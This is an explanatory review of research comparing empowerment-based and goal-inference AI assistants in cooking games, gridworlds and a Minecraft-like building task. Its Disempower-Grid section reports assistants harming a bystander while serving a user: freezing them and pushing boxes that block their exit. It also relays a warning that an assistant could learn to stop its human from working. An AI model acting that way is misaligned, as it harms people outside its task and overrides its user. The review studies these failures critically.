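Myers and colleagues do not state how many points a soup earned or how long a game lasted, and these settings vary between versions of the game. In *DPMT* (2025), for example, players earn 15 points for a dish and lose 5 for a missed order. Carroll and colleagues show their trained pairs' scores in bar charts without exact figures, so a precise comparison with those pairs isn't possible.

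To filter out bad recordings, Carroll and colleagues estimated what one person could score alone in about 1,200 steps. Dividing those estimates by three gives a rough reference score for a standard game.

| Layout | One person alone, 400 steps | Cloned human with random assistant | Cloned human with ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | about 73 | 69 | 91 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | about 93 | 59 | 72 |
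| Coordination Ring | about 50 | 6 | 8 |

If the scoring matches, Cramped Room is the only layout where the cloned human with ESR does better than a person cooking alone. In Coordination Ring, the team delivers 0.42 soups per game with ESR and 0.30 with the random assistant, a 40% improvement that amounts to one extra soup about every eight games.

A different scoring system would not easily explain the low scores in Coordination Ring, because changing the points per soup would multiply the scores in all three kitchens by the same factor, and changing the length of the game would have a roughly similar effect. One person alone scores about 1.5 times as much in Cramped Room as in Coordination Ring, but the team with ESR scores 11 times as much. Something about the ring seems to have stopped these teams from cooking. An obvious possible cause is that the cloned human got stuck against its partner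 in the narrow loop.

The human model should have been capable of more. Carroll and colleagues report that most of their clones, when paired with copies of themselves, performed about as well as an average person in this kitchen. The version used with ESR may have performed worse because Myers and colleagues ran a faster reimplementation of the game, and small differences in the rules can make a cloned policy less effective. Versions differ, for instance, in whether a full pot starts cooking by itself or a cook has to switch it on.

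The Cramped Room result is the best evidence for ESR in this game because it has the most training runs, the widest lead over random and a score that suggests the players worked as a team.

### Following the human or finishing a soup

Myers and colleagues use a scene from Coordination Ring to illustrate what ESR learned. One pot is empty and another is nearly full. The assistant waits until the human puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds another to the same pot. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the human's lead because its reward is the influence of the human's actions.

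Following the human delays one soup by the time it takes to fetch an onion. The nearly full pot holds two onions, and the human has just put one in the other pot, so the two soups need three more onions in total. If the assistant fills the nearly full pot, that soup can start cooking straight away. If it follows the human, both pots hold two onions and neither soup can start until the next onion arrives. In either case, the second soup has to wait for the last of these three onions.

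With two onions in each pot, the human's next onion can complete either soup. If the assistant had instead finished the nearly full pot, that onion would only have brought the other pot from one onion to two. The assistant has given up a little speed so that the human can decide which soup to finish.

This is a reasonable trade if the human has a plan that the assistant can't see. But when every soup is worth 20 points, the choice between pots has no value in itself, and finishing a soup is usually better. Waiting for the human to start can also waste a lot of time if the human is slow.

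A single scene is weak evidence of how the assistant usually behaves, and Myers and colleagues do not report how often it did this. The assistant may also have chosen the pot that the human had started because it was closer. An assistant that inferred the human's current sub-task could well have made the same choice, since putting an onion in an empty pot suggests that the human means to fill it.

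An assistant trained on the soup reward faced a similar choice in the same kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that its choice depended on its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently relying on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to carry the onion to the upper pot, which needed only one more, and so secured at least one soup.

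### Inferring which sub-task a partner is doing

The best-known inference method for cooking games is Bayesian Delegation, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Too many cooks*. Both cooks know the recipe but can't communicate, so each has to work out who is doing which sub-task, such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate.

The method keeps a probability for every allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations. The cooks take different sub-tasks in two of these and share one sub-task in the other two. The probabilities start higher for allocations whose sub-tasks are quick to complete, and are zero for any allocation with a sub-task that can't start yet. After each step, the assistant updates them by Bayes' rule, using the noisily rational model of behaviour from the first section. It then acts on the most likely allocation.

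For example, suppose the sub-tasks are to chop a tomato and to chop a lettuce, and all four allocations start at 0.25. The partner steps towards the tomato, a move that has probability 0.7 if the tomato is the partner's job and 0.1 if it isn't. Leaving aside the assistant's own moves, the two allocations that give the partner the tomato rise to 0.4375 each, and the other two fall to 0.0625 each. The assistant is now 87.5% sure of what the partner is doing, but it still can't tell whether to help with the tomato or start on the lettuce. Unequal starting probabilities can break this tie, and so can the assistant's own moves, because the method treats those moves as evidence that both cooks can see.

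Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 random seeds. The cooks had to prepare one dish within 100 steps. There were four simpler versions for comparison:

- Fixed Beliefs starts with the same probabilities but never updates them.
- Uniform Priors updates its probabilities but starts with all possible allocations equally likely.
- Divide and Conquer never lets two cooks share a sub-task.
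- Greedy does whatever it can finish fastest and ignores its partner.

A "shuffle" in the table is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping left and then right.

| Method | Steps, two of the same type | Sub-tasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 ± 1.4 | 98% | 1.0 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 ± 1.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 50.0 ± 0.8 |
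| Uniform Priors | 50.4 ± 2.0 | 94% | 5.3 | 48.8 ± 0.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 ± 2.4 | 61% | 13.1 | 62.5 ± 0.8 |
| Greedy | 71.1 ± 2.4 | 57% | 17.2 | 63.4 ± 0.8 |

Bayesian Delegation is the fastest, but when two cooks of the same type work together, little of its advantage comes from watching the partner. Fixed Beliefs, which learns nothing from the partner's behaviour, takes only 2.3 steps longer, or about one standard error. Good starting probabilities and the option of sharing a sub-task matter much more.

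Updating beliefs about the other cooks matters more when their plans can diverge. A salad can be assembled in three orders, and in a kitchen divided by a counter, neither cook can make it alone. Cooks that don't update often get stuck there, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put one down. With three cooks, Bayesian Delegation takes 34.5 steps, while Fixed Beliefs takes 41.3.

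The pairings with the Greedy cook most closely resemble an assistant helping a person who makes no allowance for it. Two Greedy cooks take 71.1 steps. Replacing one of them with Fixed Beliefs reduces this to 63.3, and replacing it with Bayesian Delegation reduces it to 58.9. Inference seems to help, although the difference between Fixed Beliefs and Bayesian Delegation is just under two standard errors.

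Wang and colleagues showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities matched their answers better than those of the four simpler versions. This supports it as a model of how people interpret behaviour, but nobody cooked with any of these programs, so the researchers did not test how well it would help people.

Laidlaw and Dragan also found little benefit from observing the partner. They trained assistants to cook with a wide range of simulated people and gave some of the assistants a memory of what the partner had done earlier in the game. The assistants with a memory did about as well as those without, possibly because the ones with a memory were harder to train.

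These results can't be compared with ESR's because the kitchens, recipes and scoring are all different. Bayesian Delegation also requires a list of sub-tasks and a model of the game accurate enough to plan with, while ESR needs neither but has to practise with the human. A fair test would have to consider these requirements as well as how much soup each method produces.

### Cooking studies from 2025 and 2026

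As of December 2026, no known study had directly compared an empowerment assistant with a strong intention-inference partner in a cooking game. This is a little odd, since Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

Their own assistant would be a strong baseline to compare ESR against. They trained a group of partners in many randomly generated kitchens and saved copies at early, middle and late stages of training. The assistant then learned to cook with all these copies and to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. In 200-step games with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other methods, none based on empowerment. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

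The assistant predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal state carried information about the partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues caution that this information is about broad skill, not a particular partner's intentions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) faces a related limit, because knowing what a partner can do is not enough to predict what they will do when several strategies are equally good.

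Some newer cooking tests would not settle the question. In *DuoCook* (2026), for instance, one model controls both cooks, so it has no independent partner whose intentions it could infer.

Kitchens with more than one kind of dish are more promising, because the human's goal can then be uncertain. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version in which the cooks have to settle on one of several recipes as they play. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the simulated human wants to make tomato soup, but the assistant has trained only with partners that make onion soup, so it adds onions to the tomatoes and produces a mixture worth nothing.

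A good goal-inference assistant should see the human carrying tomatoes and bring more. ESR might do the same if it learned to follow the human's lead, as it did with the half-filled pot. But its reward depends on how much the human's actions change the outcome, not on the outcome's value, so the reward can be just as high when the soup is worthless.

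## Gridworlds with a bystander

In the experiments so far, the assistant had one person to help. An assistant in a hospital ward or a shared home also affects people it isn't there to help. Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid to measure this effect. Each one contains a user, whom the assistant tries to help, and a bystander.

In its first version, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reported that an assistant trained to raise one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's. It concluded that objectives that ignore goals can seem safe with one person and become harmful with two. All the assistants in that version had such objectives. The 2026 revision adds an assistant that pursues the user's goal, which harms the bystander at least as often as the others do.

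### Layouts, humans and assistants

The main experiment uses 5×5 grids, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. Boxes can block people's way, as in the single-user block task that the experiment extends. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, earn one point for reaching it, and then get a new goal in another open cell. Both are programs that plan their routes with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and neither learns from the assistant's behaviour. Each episode lasts 50 steps.

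An embodied assistant occupies a cell and can push the boxes next to it, or also pull them in some versions. A non-embodied assistant has no position and can move any box on the grid to an adjacent open cell. At the highest level of ability, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

The layout generator puts the user in a cell with few open neighbours, places boxes beside it, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore starts out needing help, while the bystander starts with a clear route and has more to lose than to gain from changes to the room. Results from these layouts are a poor guide to how often an assistant would harm bystanders in general.

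On each layout, Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to get the user to the goal. The second represents goal inference in this experiment, but according to the paper's appendix it observes the user's goal, so it is an oracle in the sense used so far.

An assistant that had to infer the goal might do less harm, because it would hesitate before rearranging the room, or more, because it would sometimes clear the way to the wrong place as well as the right one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so its results apply only to assistants that know the goal.

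### How often the bystander lost control

Yang and colleagues compare each trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random in the same layout. They estimate the bystander's empowerment at every step of an episode and add up the estimates, with a discount for later steps. If $J_B$ is this total, the loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $D_B > 0$. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with the ability levels in the paper's order.

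| Assistant's ability | Trained on the user's empowerment | Told the user's goal | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 43% | 49% | no |
| Level 2 | 56% | 61% | no |
| Level 3 | 31% | 58% | yes |
| Level 4 (can freeze the bystander) | 27% | 96% | yes |

The goal-directed assistant does harm in a larger share of layouts at every level, but the gap is statistically significant only at levels 3 and 4. Yang and colleagues used chi-square tests, which treat the two sets of layouts as unrelated. Both assistants worked on the same layouts, so a paired test would be more sensitive. Even with a paired test, the level 1 gap could be significant only if the goal-directed assistant did harm in every layout where the empowerment assistant did, and the level 2 gap could not be significant.

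The shares are harder to interpret than they look, because the definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, and the estimates contain some noise from randomly sampling futures. If a trained assistant affected the bystander exactly as much as a random one, noise alone would produce a drop in about half of the layouts.

With 100 layouts, 43%, 49%, 56% and 58% are all compatible with such a coin toss, and 61% is borderline. Only 96% is clearly above one half. The empowerment assistant's 31% and 27% are clearly below it, so at the two highest levels of ability the bystander usually had more control with this assistant than with a random one. Yang and colleagues summarise their results as disempowerment in 27–96% of layouts, which obscures that the bystander usually benefited at the lower end of that range.

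A random assistant that can move any box is a weak baseline, though, because the bystander could still be worse off than with no assistant. The average loss in bits, relative to an idle assistant, would measure harm better than the share of layouts with any loss.

The empowerment assistant's share also falls from 56% at level 2 to 31% at level 3, so more ability does not always lead to more harm. This may be partly because an assistant without a body can't physically block anyone.

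### Freezing the bystander

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the freeze action explains the last row of the table. A frozen bystander can't walk into the user's path. An assistant that is rewarded each time the user reaches a goal benefits from every step the user saves, and it loses no reward by freezing the bystander.

The empowerment assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander. The bystander affects the user's three-step empowerment only when the two are close enough to get in each other's way within three steps. When they are farther apart, freezing the bystander does not change the reward, and the assistant does better to use the step to move a box.

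An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment can still learn to freeze people. In a hand-designed layout from the 2025 version, where a freeze lasted four steps, it froze the bystander more and more often as training went on. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. The low share at level 4 therefore depends on the layouts, and the objective itself does not rule out freezing.

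The choice of reference matters here too. If the random assistant picks from all its actions, it sometimes freezes the bystander by accident. If freezing is one of 20 actions, the bystander is frozen about 14% of the time, since a freeze in any of the last three steps is enough. An assistant that never freezes anyone looks better against this reference, which probably lowers the empowerment assistant's 27%. This reference also makes the 96% more striking, because it means the goal-directed assistant left the bystander with less control than an assistant that froze people at random.

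### What the estimate measures

The paper defines effective empowerment by everyone's actual behavior, but the published algorithm relies on random moves instead. For each action the person could take now, it simulates many three-step futures. In the first step, the person takes that action while everyone else moves at random. For the remaining two steps, everyone moves at random, including the person and the assistant. The score is the mutual information between the person's first action and final position.

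Only one of the three actions counts, so the scores are low. The algorithm would give about 0.70 bits for a human alone in the centre of an empty 5×5 board who can stay put or step in four directions. The capacity over three steps is 4.39 bits, because the human can reach 21 cells. A trapped human scores zero on both measures.

The trained assistant also plays no part in the simulated futures. It affects the bystander's score only through situations it has already created, such as a box in a doorway or a freeze that has not worn off. If an assistant has learned to block whichever exit the bystander heads for, the bystander has almost no influence in that room. But the algorithm records hardly any loss as long as both exits are open when it takes the measurement. The definition in the text would account for this loss.

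Yang and colleagues had a good reason to depart from the written definition, however. The humans are planners and the state includes their goals, so their actual moves are almost completely predictable and carry hardly any information. Under that definition, both people would score close to zero with any assistant, leaving nothing to compare. The 2025 version's formula explicitly includes the uniformly random human, so it describes the calculation more accurately.

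The reported figures are best read as a measure of how much control someone moving at random would have in the room. That control is sensible to protect, but it isn't the quantity that ESR estimates from the human's real behaviour. Since the empowerment assistant learns from the same estimate used for the reported figures, it is also rewarded when the user would have influence if the assistant then acted at random, but not for influence that depends on what the assistant chooses to do next.

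### Blocked goals, bottlenecks and people left behind

Yang and colleagues also looked at how the harm arose in individual layouts. In some, the assistant blocked the bystander's goal, and in others it turned an open route into a bottleneck or left someone trapped.

An example from the 2025 version shows how little the user may gain from this. The assistant pushes a box to the right to give the user more room, and the box blocks the hallway the bystander needs to leave through. The assistant could pull the box back but never does. Stepping aside and leaving the box where it was would have helped the user just as much. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment has no reason to prefer either move.

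In another test from that version, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It gave the user less help but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. This counts against the idea that weaker assistants are safer for third parties, since an assistant that can't pull can't undo a bad push.

The revised paper includes a theorem about when such harm adds up. It concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, relative to the reference assistant. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant takes enough of these actions that the resulting loss exceeds the bystander's gains from everything else the assistant does. For instance, five extra actions of this kind that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits outweigh gains of 0.6 bits elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses. It does not predict which rooms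 offer such actions, though Yang and colleagues point to bottlenecks that the assistant controls as one case.

The paper reports how well the assistants served their own users only as learning curves for four sample layouts, with no overall figure. An assistant that knows the goal should earn its user more points than one that doesn't, and the harm to the bystander at level 4 might be a side effect of much better service. The harm might also bring the user no benefit, as with the box in the hallway. An average user reward for each cell of the table would have helped to settle this. Without it, the table ranks the assistants only by their effect on the bystander.

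### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tested this with an objective they call joint empowerment, the sum of the two people's empowerments.

They credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that work uses the name for a different quantity. It measures how much information all the agents' joint actions carry about the next state, and adds this to the team's shared reward. Suppose a door opens only when exactly one of two people pulls a lever. Together they control the door completely, which gives 1 bit. If each expects the other to pull at random half the time, neither controls it alone, so their individual empowerments sum to zero. Van der Heiden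 and colleagues found that their measure improved coordination among teammates with a common task, which is little evidence about a bystander with separate interests.

Yang and colleagues generated 110 variations of a layout with a narrow hallway. They moved the goal and the key a person had to collect before entering it, but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box in and block it. This 96% rate is far above the 43–56% that the same objective produced at levels 1 and 2 of the main experiment, because all 110 variations share the same bottleneck, which makes them more like repeated tests of one room than tests of 110 different rooms.

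In the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had done harm, joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Across these layouts, the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the user-only assistant, but the user's was significantly lower. In the original layout, both people still did significantly better than with a random assistant.

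The two percentages may be swapped. In a more detailed count in the 2025 version, the bystander's empowerment rose in 51 of 106 layouts (48%), and the bystander was still disempowered in the other 55. Where joint empowerment helped, the bystander's empowerment ended up 2.08% above the random baseline. In the remaining layouts it was 0.59% below, a difference that could be due to chance. Joint empowerment removed most of the harm but gave the bystander little more than a random assistant would.

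*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), an earlier one-page abstract for a cognitive science conference, gave a more optimistic account. It described extensions that let an assistant empower one person "without harming another", but contained no figures. The later results support this claim only in that the bystander suffers no significant loss on average, and the abstract does not mention the resulting loss to the user.

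Equal weights may hurt the user more than is necessary to protect the bystander. In the hallway example, two moves help the user equally and only one traps the bystander, so even a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment would be enough for the assistant to choose the harmless move. A large weight matters only when the two people's interests conflict, and then the user loses something. Yang and colleagues mention the weighted sum $J_U + \lambda J_B$, but they test joint empowerment only at $\lambda = 1$. Testing smaller values would show how much of the user's loss was avoidable.

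### Other ways to share control

A plain sum can also protect the bystander too little. Suppose the user and the bystander each have 1 bit of empowerment, and the assistant can raise the user's to 3 bits by reducing the bystander's to zero. The sum rises from 2 to 3, so the assistant does so.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that resists such trades. They measure a person's power $I_h$ as the logarithm of the effective number of goals the person can reach, and combine the power of several people as

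$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, the trade above lowers $P$ from 0 to $-0.17$, so the assistant refuses it, and would refuse even if the user's power became unlimited. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, as long as $k \leq 2^\xi - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit. Protecting one person against three others therefore takes $\xi = 2$.

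People with more options get less protection. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate the trade-offs for $\xi = 1$ in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which presents an earlier version of the proposal. If one person loses one of many options, an equally powerful person must gain two to make up for it, or someone who already has twice as many options must gain five.

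The formula treats everyone alike, which causes a problem in Disempower-Grid, where the user starts out trapped. Suppose the user has 0 bits and the bystander has 1, and the only way to free the user, giving them 3 bits, is to trap the bystander. With $\xi = 1$, this raises $P$ from $-0.58$ to $-0.17$, so the assistant would do it. The guarantee about a person's last bit doesn't apply, because the user started with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a related objective in a gridworld, and in all five runs it fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. That gridworld had only one human, so the part of the formula that shares power between people remains untested.

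A rule that compares the bystander's situation with how it started would fit the problem more closely. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a reward of its own plus a weighted share of how well others can expect to do once it has finished. In one variant, the others' part of the reward is

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big),$$

where $V$ is a possible account of how much someone stands to gain from each state, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ the final one. The agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start, and gains nothing by leaving them better off. It therefore has no incentive to divert help from its own user to the bystander. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that looks only at whoever would be worst off.

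Their method requires probabilities over what other people want. Replacing $V$ with the bystander's empowerment would remove that requirement and give an assistant that serves its user while trying not to reduce anyone else's control. Depending on the penalty's weight, a large enough gain for the user could still outweigh it. The penalty would also need a better baseline than a random assistant. The layout of Disempower-Grid provides one, because the bystander begins each episode with a clear path to the goal.

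## Goal inference with very many possible goals

Du and colleagues recommended empowerment when the list of possible goals is long or wrong. Their evidence about long lists came from the block-moving task, where goal inference failed in half of the centre trials when every cell was a possible goal. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained AssistanceZero, a goal-inference assistant, for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and real people found it useful.

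### A house the assistant cannot see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of cubic blocks. The world has 11×10×10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant are both players in this world, but only the human can see the plan of the house. Both can move, place blocks and break them, and both have unlimited blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one.

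The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some houses for testing, so the assistant never encountered them during training. Earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

Singling out one of $10^{400}$ equally likely goals would take about 1,329 bits of information, compared with 4.64 bits for one cell of a 5×5 board. But houses are far from random. Their walls tend to be straight and level, so an assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It can also do some useful work with very little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation that the human has already outlined.

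### Predicting cells and planning ahead

No assistant could store a separate probability for each house. AssistanceZero's neural network instead predicts how likely each cell is to contain each block type in the finished house, which takes only 11,000 probabilities. It learns to do this in practice games with a simulated human, where the training program has access to the true plan.

These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a placement over all the possible houses, because a placement affects only one cell. If the assistant puts stone in an empty cell, it gains a point in every house with stone there and loses a point in every other house. With a predicted probability $p$ of stone, the expected reward is

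$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

At $p = 0.8$, the block is worth 0.6 points on average. Below $p = 0.5$, the assistant would do better to leave the cell alone for now.

To plan further ahead, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method AlphaZero uses for chess and Go. The search simulates many continuations of the game. At each step it picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, then samples a human action from the network's predictions. When the search reaches a situation it has not examined, the network estimates the future reward from that point, and the search uses this estimate to update the value of every action that led there. The assistant then favours the actions the search tried most often.

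The network also updates its prediction of the house at every simulated step, since the human's simulated action is evidence about the plan. The search can therefore account for the benefit of waiting to see what the human does next.

The search mattered mainly for training. In the tests, an assistant that skipped the search and chose actions directly from the network's output did just as well.

### Results with simulated builders

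Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans for the assistant to practise with. In their recordings, people working alone finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. In the same time, two programs trained to maximise reward finished 99% or more, while three that imitated the recordings finished 30–41%. The other three combined imitation with tree search and came closest to people, at 66–75%. The assistant used in the final comparisons trained with one of these three.

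The table shows average results on the test houses, first with an imitating human and then with one that also planned.

| Simulated human and assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human, alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| with the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| with AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitating and planning human, alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
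| with a next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| with a predictor fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| with AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't plan ahead. An assistant trained with it easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When it couldn't, most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best version was rewarded only for what it built itself, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the human from working so that it can do the work instead.

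Training the PPO assistant to also predict the plan did not help. With otherwise identical settings, its share of the house was 2.8% with this extra training and 7.2% without. A goal prediction is apparently of little use to an assistant that hasn't learned to act on it. Memory was essential for AssistanceZero, whose contribution fell to about zero when it could see only the current state. In Overcooked, by contrast, remembering the partner's earlier actions had made little difference.

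The next-action predictor learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, and it takes that action itself when it is confident. The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* completes predictable text in a similar way. The predictor's poor result is only weak evidence against that method, because a builder can place the blocks of a wall in many orders, so the next block may be hard to predict even when the finished wall is obvious.

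### Sixteen people and an expert helper

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the fine-tuned predictor, and once with an experienced Minecraft player who could not see the plan either. The order of the last four varied.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the predictor and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, although the test was one-sided and the sample small. The expert's higher rating shows that an assistant could infer more from the same evidence, or use it better.

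Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game, shown on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant built the walls one block too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the others.

### Why a much larger goal set did less harm

Because the network has learned how houses are usually built, one broken block can change its predictions for a whole row. The 2020 baseline, the goal-inference assistant in the block-moving task, had a list of separate cells and no comparable structure to learn.

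The tasks also differ in how much harm a wrong guess does. In the building game, the human can remove a wrong block, which limits the damage and lets the assistant learn of its mistake. In the block-moving task, the human could only stand and wait beside a covered goal. A partly correct guess is also useful when building a house but may be useless when there is only one goal cell. AssistanceZero's success therefore doesn't show how well it would have moved blocks in the gridworld, but it does show that goal inference can work with a huge number of possible goals.

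Acting on the whole distribution over goals helps even when there are few possible goals. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people steer a robot arm towards a bite of food. A system that waited until it had inferred the goal with high confidence helped only 31% of the time on average. The alternative chose movements that reduced the expected remaining cost over all the bites, so it could turn the fork and approach the plate before identifying which bite the person wanted. People finished faster and used the joystick less with this second system.

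Minimising the expected cost can also stop an assistant from blocking a goal, as in the two-goal example from the block-moving task. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a similar case, where this rule is safer than sampling one goal and following the best plan for it. But the rule depends on the inferred probabilities. In one problem where these were inaccurate, it failed and sampling sometimes worked.

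In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that fetches objects in a simulated household for someone whose task it must infer. The assistant made the task 19.1% faster when it kept several weighted guesses about the task, and 10.3% faster when it was trained to produce only its best guess.

### Actions chosen to inform the assistant

People may also choose their actions partly to show the assistant what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, analyses this in its two-shape Tetris task. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the human. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

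A "literal" robot assumes that the human acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape can equally well start at the side or on top. If the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 at first, a block at the side raises it only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.33.$$

The robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. The result is the tall shape either way, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it. This happens whenever the wide shape's initial probability is below one third.

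A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the human anticipates how a literal robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes. With the paper's default amount of robot noise, a literal robot completes the tall shape with probability 0.88 if the human starts on top and 0.66 if the human starts at the side. A human who wants the tall shape therefore has a reason to start on top, so starting at the side signals the wide shape. The pragmatic robot infers this and puts its own block at the side too.

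The paper calls this robot "maximally empowering", which fits the original definition of empowerment in this example. The human's choice carries 1 bit of information about the finished shape with the pragmatic robot and none with the literal one. The pragmatic robot gives the human this control by inferring the goal better, although empowerment is not part of its objective.

The signal is reliable only if the human is close to rational. Under the paper's formulas, a block at the side raises the wide shape's probability from 0.2 to 0.71 for a human with $\beta = 5$, but only to 0.31 for one with $\beta = 1$, which is too low to change what the robot does.

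The paper proves that one round of this reasoning is enough to match an oracle if every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. But a game that meets this condition cannot have more goals than the human has actions. The building game has a little over 20,000 actions, so one action cannot identify one of $10^{400}$ houses. The paper leaves signals that take several steps to future work. Its experiments, which had no human participants, compare the two robots' beliefs in the two-shape task across a range of initial probabilities and levels of human rationality. They do not directly test large goal sets.

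Assuming that people are trying to inform the robot is also risky. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a pragmatic robot never does better than a literal one when the person isn't trying to inform it. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, 80% want the tall one, and nobody signals. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot would always be right if everyone signaled, but here it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape and is right only 60% of the time.

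Real people fall in between. Milli and Dragan used recordings in which people moved through a gridworld to show which colours of tile were safe. Of the participants told to teach, 70% fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone simply doing the task. If 70% of people signalled in the Tetris task, the pragmatic robot would be right 88% of the time, still more often than the literal robot. In the gridworld data, though, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, a difference that could be due to chance.

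*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. That is true in the Tetris task, where anyone who knows the signals can get either shape. But people who want the more common shape are worse off if they don't know that their first block will be taken as a signal.

### Unfamiliar goals and missing data

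Empowerment may still have an advantage when the person wants something outside the range of goals the assistant learned from. AssistanceZero's test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. Its network gives every arrangement of blocks some probability, so it never gives the true goal a probability of exactly zero, as the 2020 baseline could. But a person building a bridge or a maze might have to correct it constantly, and its predictions cannot represent a goal like exploring the world without building anything.

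AssistanceZero also depends on a large collection of example goals and on recordings of people at work, whereas an empowerment assistant needs no example goals. This advantage is shrinking, because the assistant in *MindZero* learns without goal labels. Its training rewards guesses about the goal that make the person's observed actions likely. In a test with 12 people, it made household tasks 19.7% faster. The method still needs a planner or a language model to estimate how likely an action is under each guess, so it replaces data about goals with assumptions about behaviour.

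Theoretical results do not guarantee that inference will work in every large game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who play the same kind of game repeatedly. In the long run, the pair achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee and relies on regular patterns in houses.

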